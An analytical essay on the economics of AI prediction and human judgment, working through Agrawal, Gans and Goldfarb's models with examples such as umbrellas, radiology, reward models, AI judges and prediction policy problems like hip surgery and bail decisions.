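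As of 2026, general-purpose language models can translate even though they learned largely from text without paired translations. Anyone with a phone can get a usable translation between major languages at almost no cost. A tourist can tolerate a wrong word on a menu, but a drug company has good reason to pay a translator to check a leaflet on doses, and the cost of that check has not fallen with the price of tokens.

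These histories complicate premise 3. In their 2016 essay, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb wrote that innovators reframed driving as a prediction problem "once prediction became cheap". But around 1990, at about the time IBM was recasting translation, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University was training a small neural network to steer a van from a human driver's example. Researchers in both fields thought of treating their problem as prediction while prediction was still expensive and poor. Cheaper and better prediction turned their experiments into products, a more modest effect than prompting the idea, though it may matter more commercially.

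### Rules and buffers

People often cope with uncertainty by always taking the same action, one that works tolerably well whatever happens. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) call this following a rule and contrast it with making a decision, which means choosing an action to suit the predicted situation. Better prediction lets people replace rules with decisions.

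Gans illustrates the difference with an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one is a nuisance worth $1 a day, getting wet is as bad as losing $5, and it rains on three days in ten. Always carrying the umbrella costs $1 a day, and never carrying it costs $1.50 a day on average. Someone who knew each morning whether it would rain could carry the umbrella only on wet days, at an average cost of 30 cents a day. The prediction is therefore worth up to 70 cents a day, because it saves that much compared with always carrying the umbrella, the cheaper of the two rules.

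If the person already owns a good raincoat, the cost of being caught in the rain falls to 50 cents. Carrying the umbrella is no longer worth the trouble even on a wet day, so the prediction is worth nothing. The raincoat is a buffer, something that limits the harm from not knowing. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from their formal model that existing buffers can hold back the adoption of AI. A manager who looks only for costly mistakes may miss the best opportunities, because buffers have already prevented those mistakes and nobody thinks of the money spent on them as a cost of uncertainty.

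Airports are the economists' favourite example. Most travellers dread missing a flight and cannot predict how long traffic and security will take, so they arrive early. Airports sell them food and goods while they wait, and make the terminal pleasant enough that they complain less. Gans calls modern terminals "cathedrals to hiding uncertainty" and contrasts them with the sparse terminals that serve private jets. In *Power and Prediction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) use the same comparison to imagine how better prediction might change airports.

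The comparison shows what a terminal looks like when nobody has to wait, but private passengers avoid waiting mostly because the plane waits for them. An airline passenger needs to know how long the journey could take, as well as how long it usually takes. If it takes 40 minutes on most days but 90 minutes on one day in twenty, a cautious traveller will allow 90 minutes every time unless a model can predict which days will be slow.

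The same reasoning applies to a hospital that keeps a patient for another night of observation, which Gans describes as using a bed to wait for information. A hospital that admits 50 patients a day for an average of four days fills 200 beds. If a model could identify one patient in five who could safely leave a day earlier, the average stay would drop to 3.8 days and the hospital would need ten fewer beds. The potential saving is large, but an error could do serious harm, because a patient sent home early has no nurse nearby if they get worse.

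### Shipping before shopping

Agrawal said Amazon might gain from sending goods before customers order them, because it would reach customers before its competitors did and undecided customers might keep an item once it was on the porch.

Suppose each item a customer keeps brings Amazon $5 in extra profit, and each rejected item costs $10 to collect. At the authors' estimate of one purchase for every twenty recommendations, Amazon would lose an average of $9.25 on every item it sent. Agrawal imagined accuracy rising until customers bought as many as seven items in twenty, but Amazon would still lose $4.75 an item. If collection cost only $2, Amazon would make 45 cents an item at that higher accuracy. The accuracy Amazon needs therefore depends on the cost of collecting rejected items, which is consistent with Gans's view that logistics is the hard part.

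In a less ambitious version, a company moves stock near likely buyers before they order. An area's demand is much easier to predict than a household's. If each of 10,000 households has a 1 percent chance of buying a tube of toothpaste today, nobody can say which ones will, but total sales will usually be between 80 and 120 tubes. Errors also do little harm, because a tube left in the local warehouse can be sold tomorrow. Gans mentioned hearing of efforts in Germany to do this.

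Other departments have to be able to act on a prediction, too. If a marketing team predicts a surge in demand but the suppliers work to a fixed schedule, the prediction achieves nothing. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance and Protection*, slides for a conference in Tokyo, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) cite what they call the Bresnahan conjecture, after the economist Timothy Bresnahan. It holds that organisations that adopt AI will be modular ones, where one part can change without disrupting the rest. Gans expects the wider reorganisation to take decades.

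He also considers whether people would want such a service by looking at those who can already afford it. Very rich people could have assistants do all their shopping and book all their travel, but not all of them do. This suggests that some shoppers value choosing for themselves and would not give it up if predictions became more accurate.

### Whether recasting changes the problem

Recasting a task as prediction can replace it with an easier one. A record of human driving includes the times people drove too fast or braked too late, and a program that predicts their behaviour perfectly will do the same. In 2016 Agrawal and his coauthors framed the machine's task as answering "What would a human driver do?", but in 2018 Agrawal specified a good human driver. Someone must then decide which drivers the program should learn from, and the recordings don't show which ones to choose.

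Agrawal's advice to executives in the same interview implies a reply, that the builders should decide carefully what they want to predict. He observed that business schools say they want the best students without saying whether they mean academic results, social skills or something else. In hiring, a program trained to predict whom the recruiters would choose will copy their mistakes, but one trained to predict how well people do the job need not. Agrawal cited studies in which recruits selected by the second kind of program performed better on average than those selected by human recruiters, when measured after 12, 18 and 24 months.

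This reply works best when results are plentiful and easy to record. Serious crashes are rare, so a car company that learned only from them would wait a long time for enough examples, whereas imitating human drivers provides examples every second. The objection is weaker for translation, because a competent human version is close to what the customer wants. A car company may want its cars to drive better than people do, and it then has to decide how much slower a journey should be to make a crash less likely. Recorded speeds show the compromise drivers accepted, but pedestrians might have chosen a different one.

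## Judgment, the part of a decision that prediction leaves out

Premise 4 is that cheap machine prediction raises the value of data, judgment and action. Agrawal and colleagues model judgment formally in their 2019 chapter. Textbook decision theory assumes that people know how good each action would be in each situation and are unsure only which situation will arise. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that people need time and effort to work out these payoffs, and they call this work judgment.

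Card fraud shows what judgment involves. If a bank is certain whether a payment is fraudulent, it knows whether to approve it. When the bank is unsure, it also has to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer and how much by paying a thief. Suppose these losses are $10 and $190. At a 5 percent chance of fraud, approving the payment and refusing it would each lose the bank $9.50 on average, so it should refuse any payment with a higher chance than that. A fraud detector can estimate the chance of fraud, but someone at the bank has to decide that turning away an honest customer costs $10.

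### The model with free judgment

The economists' model has two states of the world, with probabilities μ and 1−μ, and two actions. The safe action has a payoff of S in both states. The risky action has a payoff of R with probability v and r otherwise, drawn independently for each state, where R > S > r. Prediction reveals which state will occur, and judgment reveals the risky action's payoff in that state.

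Suppose a couple is choosing between a museum and an island they have never visited. They would score the museum 7 in any weather and the island either 10 or 0. Six days in ten are dry at this time of year. They do not know whether they would like the island on a dry day, when it is crowded, or on a wet day, when it is empty and muddy, and they put the chance of liking it at one half in each case. In the model's terms, R = 10, r = 0, S = 7, μ = 0.6 and v = 0.5.

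With neither prediction nor judgment, the island has an expected score of 5, so they choose the museum and get 7. A perfect weather prediction does not change their choice, because even if they know the day will be dry, they do not know whether they like crowded islands, and the island's expected score is still 5.

Now suppose they can work out their own tastes at no cost but cannot predict the weather. There is one chance in four that the island would suit them in both kinds of weather, in which case they go and score 10. If they would like it only when it is dry, it scores 6 on average, and if only when it is wet, 4. Both are worse than the museum. Their expected score is therefore

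$$v^2R + (1-v^2)S = 0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times 7 = 7.75$$

With both inputs, they know the weather and whether they would enjoy the island in it. Half the time they would, so the expected score is

$$vR + (1-v)S = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$$

Prediction and judgment each make the other more valuable, which is premise 4. Judgment raises the value that prediction adds from 0 to 0.75, and the value of judgment itself rises from 0.75 to 1.5 when prediction is available.

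The finding that prediction is worthless on its own depends on the couple having no idea what they like. If they thought there was an 80 percent chance of enjoying the island in dry weather and a 20 percent chance in wet weather, a perfect prediction would raise their expected score from 7 to 7.6 without further thought. Most people start with some idea of what they like, so a person with only a prediction would be less helpless than the model implies.

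### When judgment takes time

Agrawal and colleagues then make judgment slow. Someone who thinks about one state for one period finds the answer with probability λ. If they fail, they can try again in the next period, but each period of delay shrinks the payoff to a fraction δ of what it was. Adding up the chances of finding the answer now, one period later, two periods later and so on gives what might be called the discounted quality of judgment:

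$$\hat{\lambda} = \lambda + (1-\lambda)\delta\lambda + (1-\lambda)^2\delta^2\lambda + \dots = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}$$

A quality of 1 means the couple decide at once. If they instead have an even chance of making up their minds in each period, and each period of delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, the quality is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Slow thinking then reduces their payoff by about 9 percent on average.

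With a perfect weather prediction, they need to think only about the coming weather. Their expected score is 8.5 times the quality of their judgment, which beats the museum's score of 7 if that quality is above 7/8.5, or about 0.82.

Without a prediction, they have two sensible plans. The quick plan is to think only about dry days, which are more common, and go to the island if they would like it then. Since they have not thought about wet days, the island is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 to them. The quick plan's score is therefore 7.5 multiplied by the quality of judgment, which makes it better than the museum when quality is above about 0.93. The thorough plan is to think about wet days as well before committing to the island. It is better than the quick plan when quality is above 8/8.5, or about 0.94.

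| Quality of judgment | Best score without prediction | Best score with perfect prediction | What prediction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.94 | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.98 | 7.51 | 8.33 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

Better judgment increases what prediction adds until judgment reaches 0.94, then reduces it. In the terms of the model's Proposition 2, prediction and judgment are complements until judgment is good enough for the thorough plan, and substitutes afterwards. Prediction saves people from thinking about situations that will not arise, so it helps less when they think quickly enough to consider every situation.

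The abstract of the 2018 version describes prediction and judgment as complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". That condition fits the lower limit of about 0.82, below which thinking takes too long to be worthwhile even with a prediction. The abstract omits the upper limit, above which judgment is so easy that improving it makes prediction less valuable.

Prediction and judgment are "substitutes" here only in the sense that prediction reduces the gain from improving judgment that is already very good. Raising the quality of judgment from 0.98 to 1 adds 0.17 with prediction and 0.24 without. Having someone who can judge is still more worthwhile with prediction, because judgment of quality 0.98 is worth 1.33 with it and 0.51 without. An employer with good prediction software would therefore gain more than before from hiring a person of sound judgment, but less from training that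 person to judge even faster.

Real decisions involve more than two states. Agrawal and colleagues find that adding states a machine cannot predict lowers the value of both prediction and judgment, because people more often choose the safe action. When the machine can predict more of the states, better judgment becomes more valuable again.

Automation complicates this result, because a machine can carry out people's judgment without them if they can write down in advance what to do in every situation. The economists explain self-driving vehicles in these terms, since describing what a car should do in a given situation is fairly easy and the difficult part was recognising the situation. They also doubt the common view that people will keep the advantage in complex tasks, calling it "not at all obvious". When nobody can predict what will happen, the best choice is often a standard response,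 which a machine can also follow.

The basic model also assumes that after each decision people forget what they worked out and must judge the next case afresh. This assumption suits a couple who visit an island once, but a bank can work out the cost of refusing an honest customer and apply the figure to millions of payments. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of their results still hold when judgment builds up as experience, but judgment that people can record and reuse is also easier to automate.

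### Two kinds of judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb qualified premise 4 in the same year they published their book. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they found that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgment and lowers the returns to others, and concluded that "not all human judgment will be a complement to AI". They also found that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would lead to a better decision.

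*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents a more general model of tools for thinking, which covers ordinary computers and generative AI as well as prediction. It separates two abilities. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the situation is known, which is close to their original meaning of judgment. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be started or improved.

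A better tool always makes opportunity judgment more valuable. Suppose a designer keeps improving a product until they can't think of another improvement. A designer who finds the next improvement 80 percent of the time will make four on average, and one who finds it 90 percent of the time will make nine. If software raises the net benefit of each improvement by $100, the first designer gains $400 on average and the second gains $900.

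AI usually makes payoff judgment more valuable too. In the 2025 paper's medical example, a doctor diagnoses a patient and may or may not be able to identify a treatment. Suppose treating a correctly diagnosed patient is worth 10, treating the wrong disease is worth −5, and AI raises the accuracy of diagnosis from 70 to 90 percent. The AI is then worth 2.7 per patient to a doctor who can identify a treatment 90 percent of the time, but only 0.6 to one who can do so 20 percent of the time.

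The exception arises because people put in less effort when they have a good tool. If doctors cut their effort so much that the final diagnosis is less accurate than before, the ability to act on it loses value. In the version of the model that Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, the worker cuts effort until accuracy returns to its old level, so the tool saves effort but doesn't change the value of payoff judgment.

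The evidence on this distinction is thin. Agrawal and colleagues cite one experiment, by Roldán-Monés, in which randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition received an AI tool. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in areas such as credibility and refuting their opponents. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the tool replaced skill in wording arguments and made judgment more valuable. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure judgment separately.

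### Radiology as a test

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared the profession to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

Agrawal and colleagues used his forecast to test their distinction. In a simplified view of the job, a radiologist looks at an image and tells another doctor how likely various conditions are. This is prediction, and a machine may take it over. The doctor then has to decide whether to do a biopsy, removing tissue for testing. One of the main uses of a scan is to give doctors enough confidence to skip a biopsy, so the economists expected better prediction to lead to fewer invasive examinations.

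The decision still depends on payoffs. In the liver report that the chapter quotes, the chance that the mass is malignant is about one in three, so a biopsy is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If the chance were one in 21, a miss would have to be more than 20 times as bad. The scan does not show how much worse a miss would be, and the answer may differ between a healthy 40-year-old and a frail 90-year-old.

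In their 2019 paper on jobs, Agrawal and colleagues went through the 29 tasks that an American occupational database lists for radiologists. Image-recognition software directly affected only two, both of which involve interpreting images. The others included explaining results to doctors and patients, supervising staff, performing image-guided biopsies and teaching. However, the count does not measure how long each task takes. If a radiologist spends most of the day reading images, automating one task out of 29 could still remove most of the work.

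The paper also discusses whether radiologists would keep the remaining tasks. A family doctor or even a social worker might be better placed to weigh the options with a patient, and experienced technologists might supervise other technologists. The value of judgment could therefore rise without benefiting the people who used to make the predictions.

In the decade since Hinton's forecast, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9 percent in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 job postings for radiologists had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton said in 2025 that his forecast had been only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI.

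This counts against the forecast, but it is weaker evidence for premise 4. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have increased demand for medical care in general. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with software would lose that income, however accurate the software was. High pay could therefore reflect the value of radiologists' judgment, a shortage of doctors or the legal need for a physician's signature, and the figures do not separate these explanations.

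Doctors did begin to work differently. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which reported results in 2025 for more than 100,000 women, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found 29 percent more cancers. Despite the reduction in reading in that trial, the profession as a whole remained short of people.

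Wu also points to a difficulty with treating prediction and judgment as separate skills. Doctors cannot safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong, and radiologists have traditionally learned this by reading scans themselves. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, similarly argues that AI did not eliminate the occupation but "may be eliminating the way in" for beginners. Jones directs workforce training at the University of California, San Francisco, and so has an interest in promoting new routes into the field. Still, if people acquire judgment by making predictions, leaving prediction to machines could make good judges scarcer, which might raise their pay for a while but would not help patients.

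The same article reports a shortage of radiologic technologists, who take the images. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than its size would suggest. This shortage would be consistent with data being a complement to cheap prediction, but it could also be explained by the region's rapid ageing and the fact that about 600 of its technologists are 55 or older.

### Why the effect on jobs is ambiguous

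Radiology was one case in a wider argument. In the 2019 paper, Agrawal and colleagues identify four direct effects of machine prediction on work, which can offset one another.

Machines may take over the prediction, as when software screens job applications. Automating the prediction may also make it worthwhile to automate the decision that follows. In Australia's remote Pilbara region, for example, Rio Tinto first had people drive mining trucks from offices in Perth, then introduced dozens of self-driving trucks in 2016, once machines could predict hazards on the road.

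In other cases, prediction improves decisions that people still make themselves. ODS Medical developed a pen-like device that predicts, with more than 90 percent accuracy, whether a patch of brain tissue is cancerous. Surgeons can use it during an operation to remove less healthy tissue and leave less of the tumour behind. Finally, better prediction may allow decisions that nobody could sensibly make before, although the economists had few examples of this in 2019.

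One program can have different effects in different jobs. Google's Smart Reply suggests three possible answers to an email. For an executive assistant who drafts replies for a manager to approve, the program may do the whole task. A loan clerk who answers routine inquiries can save time with the suggestions but still has to choose what to send. The occupational database lists this task for nine occupations, and the economists expected the program to replace labour in the executive assistant's job and assist it in the other eight.

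Effects on other people's work add to the uncertainty. When eBay introduced better machine translation, trade on the platform rose by 17.5 percent, according to a study the economists cite. Translators may have lost work, but other people had to make, pack and send the extra goods. Software that predicts which molecules could make useful drugs may increase demand for laboratory staff to test them.

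The effect on jobs also depends on how much demand rises when the price falls. If AI cuts the time needed to read a scan by a quarter, hospitals must order a third more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy. They will need more radiologists if scans increase by half, and fewer if the number of scans stays the same. The outcome can't be predicted from the type of task that AI automates alone, and Agrawal and colleagues leave the question to evidence from particular industries.

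### Whether judgment is a prediction problem

All these results assume that machines cannot supply judgment. In the 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that working out payoffs "requires human understanding of the situation: it is not a prediction problem". They took this view because they knew of no way for an AI to infer what a person values, apart from "rudimentary experimentation in closed environments".

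By then researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. The method is now a standard part of training language models. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

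$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here r is an answer's score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer A, and a two-point difference gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the choices people made. Developers can then use the scores to train a language model without asking a person about every answer.

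The program uses people's past choices to infer what they would choose next, which is prediction under the economists' broad definition. The economists' claims that AI predicts and that judgment is not a prediction problem therefore conflict unless they narrow the meaning of either "prediction" or "judgment".

Training a reward model on human comparisons also changes the cost of judgment. If a company pays $2 for each of 100,000 comparisons and uses the resulting model 100 million times, the human judgment behind each use costs 0.2 cents. People still supplied that judgment, but the company spreads its cost over many decisions, much as a bank spreads the cost of training a fraud detector over many payments.

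The distinction between prediction and judgment has a partial defence. A reward model predicts which answer people will choose, but people may prefer a confident answer to a correct one, or flattery to useful criticism, and a program trained on their choices will learn the same preferences. Someone also has to decide which people to ask and what to ask them. Working out a payoff often requires knowing what an action would cause, too, which a record of preferences may not show.

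Their 2018 paper on types of judgment offers a different defence, that people exercise judgment when nobody can describe the objective in code. This protects premise 4, but it also means that once a program learns to rank job applicants to a manager's satisfaction, ranking applicants no longer counts as judgment. The claim that machines cannot judge then stays true whatever machines learn to do, and workers can learn little from it about which skills will keep their value.

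### Whether judgment has become cheap

Lovén (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that the original argument is out of date, because AI systems that rank job applicants, review scientific papers or draft legal briefs produce "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost. Lovén expects other things to become scarce instead, namely proof that somebody has checked the work, reliable information about where it came from, the authority to make a judgment count, and a community's willingness to accept delegated thinking. Lovén suggests measuring that willingness by how many people opt out when an institution offers a human-only alternative.

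Lovén's opinion piece offers no data, and its argument depends heavily on the words "competent-looking". A legal brief that looks competent but cites the wrong law can be worse than no brief. Lovén recognises this and therefore lists verification first among the things that become scarce. But deciding whether a brief is sound is also judgment in the ordinary sense, so the argument may show only that cheap judgment of one kind increases the need for another.

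Lovén's discussion of professional licences is more useful for understanding radiology. The law still requires a licensed person to sign, while a machine does more of the work. The limited supply of licences then keeps prices high even as the cost of the work falls. On this account, radiologists' pay could rise even if the value of their judgment fell.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) starts from Jev, a program from TypeSafe AI that returns decisions with probabilities attached instead of text. The company advertises large savings over language models and named the program after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Hill does not treat the company's figures as independent evidence, and asks what would follow if machine evaluation did become very cheap.

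Hill uses "evaluation" to mean checking something against a standard, such as whether a contract contains certain clauses. Judgment means deciding which standards matter and what to conclude from the results, and authorisation means deciding that the grounds are good enough to commit the organisation. The cost of one of these activities can fall without the others becoming cheaper. A program can check every proposed investment against a minimum rate of return, but this doesn't show that the rate is sensible or that the return is what the firm should care about.

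Cheap evaluation could reduce or increase the work left for people. Suppose a firm's staff used to check 100,000 of its million transactions. If a program now checks all of them and passes 2 percent to the staff, they have 20,000 to examine. If it passes on 15 percent, they have 150,000.

A firm also cannot make machine judgments reliable just by collecting more of them. Hill cites a study by Kohli that used nine leading language models from seven families as judges on three sets of language-reasoning problems. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, their combined verdicts contained about as much information as two independent votes. A manager who sees nine models agree may think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

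Under Hill's distinctions, both sides can be partly right, because ranking and checking can come to take little effort while choosing standards still takes a lot. But in the economists' original model, working out the payoffs included everything a person had to think through, and machines can now do some of that work. Premise 4 is therefore easier to defend as a claim about choosing what to aim for than as a claim about judgment in general.

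### How well machines judge

Lower costs matter only if the judgments are good enough to use. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models could pick the proposal that experts considered better in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Newer models did no better than guessing when Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

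The test has only 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best result is close to what luck could produce, and a model that scores slightly below half doesn't necessarily have bad taste. The human figure also shows how much people can disagree about research. Even so, the rerun provides no evidence that general progress in AI had improved this kind of judgment, and choosing which project to pursue is close to what people will continue to do under premise 4.

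The economists' model cannot represent such a judge, because it allows judgment to be late but not wrong. Adding mistakes is simple. Suppose the couple planning their day out have a perfect weather prediction and an adviser who tells them at once whether they would enjoy the island. If the adviser is right with probability q, a recommended island has an expected score of 10q. They should follow the advice only if 10q is more than 7, and their overall expected score is then 5q + 3.5.

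Even a free adviser is useless to them if the adviser is right only 60 percent of the time, because a recommended island scores 6 on average and the museum scores 7. An adviser who is right 77 percent of the time raises their expected score from 7 to 7.35. These payoffs are invented, and even weak advice might help with a different choice. But the example shows why a modest difference in the quality of judgment can matter more than a huge difference in its price.

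When people check an AI's work, their checks also affect which AI is worth using. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, model AI as one source of information among several, including people's own checks and other statistical models. They find that training an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own is generally not the best policy.

To see why, suppose a hospital has 900 easy scans and 100 hard ones, and a doctor who catches every mistake the software makes on the easy scans but none on the hard ones. Program A gets 10 easy scans and 40 hard ones wrong, so it is 95 percent accurate. Program B gets 70 easy scans and 10 hard ones wrong, so it is 92 percent accurate. After the doctor has checked the results, 40 errors remain with program A and only 10 with program B.

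The hospital should choose program B, the less accurate one, as long as the doctor keeps checking. If the doctor comes to trust the software and stops checking, program A leaves 50 errors and program B leaves 80. Bryan and Gans similarly find that the best way to train an AI can change abruptly when economic conditions change. A developer therefore needs to know how people will use a prediction before deciding what makes it good.

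## When a decision needs a forecast and when it needs a cause

A phone company may know which customers are likely to leave and how much money it would lose with each one, but still not know whether a discount would persuade any of them to stay. To find out, it needs to estimate the discount's causal effect, which is the difference between what happens with the discount and what would happen without it. How much this weakens the economists' argument depends on how many decisions require a causal estimate rather than only a prediction.

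### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is. But deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought requires evidence that dances cause rain. Economists had concentrated on decisions like the rain dance. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that governments also face many decisions like the umbrella, which they call prediction policy problems, where the best choice depends on an outcome that the choice does not change.

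They express the difference with a derivative. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff. The effect on the payoff of taking a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The prediction term is the action's direct effect on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is useful if it rains and a nuisance if it doesn't, so estimating this term requires a prediction of Y. The causation term is the action's effect on the outcome multiplied by the outcome's effect on the payoff. Umbrellas don't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the causation term drops out. A rain dance could help a farmer only by bringing rain, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the prediction term drops out.

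With Gans's figures, a $1 nuisance for carrying an umbrella and a $5 loss for getting wet, the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 20 percent. Now suppose a dance costs $500 and rain would save a crop worth $10,000. The dance is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of rain by more than five percentage points, and a forecast of 30 percent, however accurate, has no bearing on that. (The $500 means that the prediction term is not quite zero, but the farmer pays the same amount in any weather and so needs no forecast to know it.)

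Some decisions need both a forecast and a causal estimate. A cycle helmet is more useful to a rider who is likely to crash, so deciding whether to wear one requires predicting the risk of a crash. Wearing a helmet might also make people ride less carefully, so the decision also requires estimating how the helmet itself changes that risk.

### Joint replacements that came too late

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is surgery to replace worn hips and knees. About 500,000 Medicare patients had it each year, at roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards has suffered for nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the surgeon's decision like the choice to carry an umbrella, because it depends on a forecast, in this case of how long the patient will live.

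The researchers found 98,090 patients who had one of these operations in 2010. They fitted a model to 65,395 of them, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims made before the surgery, such as age, symptoms, other illnesses and earlier use of health care. They kept the other 32,695 patients for testing.

With so many variables, ordinary regression would pick up patterns that arose by chance. Kleinberg and colleagues give the case of one weight estimated at 1, give or take 0.001, and another at 4, give or take 10. Someone who wants accurate predictions may do better to ignore the second variable than to trust the 4. Their method, lasso, builds in this caution by adding a penalty for large weights. In its simplest form it chooses the weights β that minimise

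$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first part is the error on past cases. The second, the penalty, grows with the size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. To set λ, the strength of the penalty, the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to nine-tenths of the fitting data and checked which value gave the best predictions for the remaining tenth.

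Of all the patients, 1.4 percent died within a month of the operation and another 4.2 percent in the following eleven months. The model identified a small group with a far higher risk, whose operations were more likely to be wasted than the low average suggests. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated giving those operations to patients with a middling predicted risk who met Medicare's guidelines but had not had surgery.

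| Riskiest share of patients | Died 1 to 12 months after surgery | Futile operations avoided a year | Spending redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million |
| 2% | 42.2% | 3,844 | $58 million |
| 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million |
| 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million |
| 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | $185 million |
| 30% | 13.6% | 16,151 | $242 million |

The article's text gives the death rate for the riskiest 1 percent as 56 percent instead of 43.5, and Kleinberg and colleagues' preliminary version has the same mismatch. The lower figure is probably right, because the text also gives this group's share of all futile operations as 10 percent. If 4.2 percent of patients died in the period, the group would account for 10.4 percent of the deaths at the lower rate and more than 13 percent at the higher one. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference, since the standard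 error on the lower figure is only 2.8 points.

After the correction, the one-year death rate in even the riskiest group is 43.5 percent, so most of these patients lived through the year. Replacing the riskiest tenth of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations, but by the researchers' count it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much benefit or harm each outcome brings, which the model does not estimate.

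This may not be purely an umbrella problem, because the operation itself can kill the patient. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore left out deaths in the first month, so that their model would predict how long patients had left rather than how dangerous surgery was. The economist Susan Athey raised another difficulty in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017). She argued that predicting who will soon die helps a hospital decide whom to leave out, but does not help with the harder, causal question of which other patients would benefit most. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this by checking whether the riskiest patients had made more visits about joint pain or had more physical therapy and injections, and they found no significant difference. That offers some reassurance, but these measures reflect how much trouble the joint was causing, not how much a new one would help.

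The simulated replacements are also a problem, because the model learned from people who had surgery and the researchers applied it to people who had not. If doctors had turned some of those people down because they looked frail in ways that insurance claims don't record, the model would underestimate their risk.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Missing outcomes are a bigger obstacle in bail decisions. A judge decides whether to release an arrested defendant until the trial, and New York law told judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan studied these decisions with the computer scientists Himabindu Lakkaraju and Jure Leskovec in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using 758,027 New York City cases. They estimated that releasing people according to a model's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7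 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. By "crime" they chiefly meant missed court dates.

Only people whom a judge releases can miss a court date, so the records do not show what the jailed defendants would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It matters mainly because judges see the defendants, which gives them information the model lacks. Suppose a judge jails the young men who seem agitated and releases the calm ones. The records then contain outcomes only for calm young men, and a model fitted to those records would wrongly rate the agitated ones as safe.

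The researchers got around this by using two facts: some judges are more lenient than others, and courts assign cases almost at random. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge, with similar defendants, releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and use the model to pick ten more to jail. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, and the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court. Because the model only picks from people the lenient judge released, the comparison cannot show what would happen if it were used to release people whom even lenient judges jail.

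*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on better methods for evaluating a system with data gathered under the existing decisions it is meant to improve.

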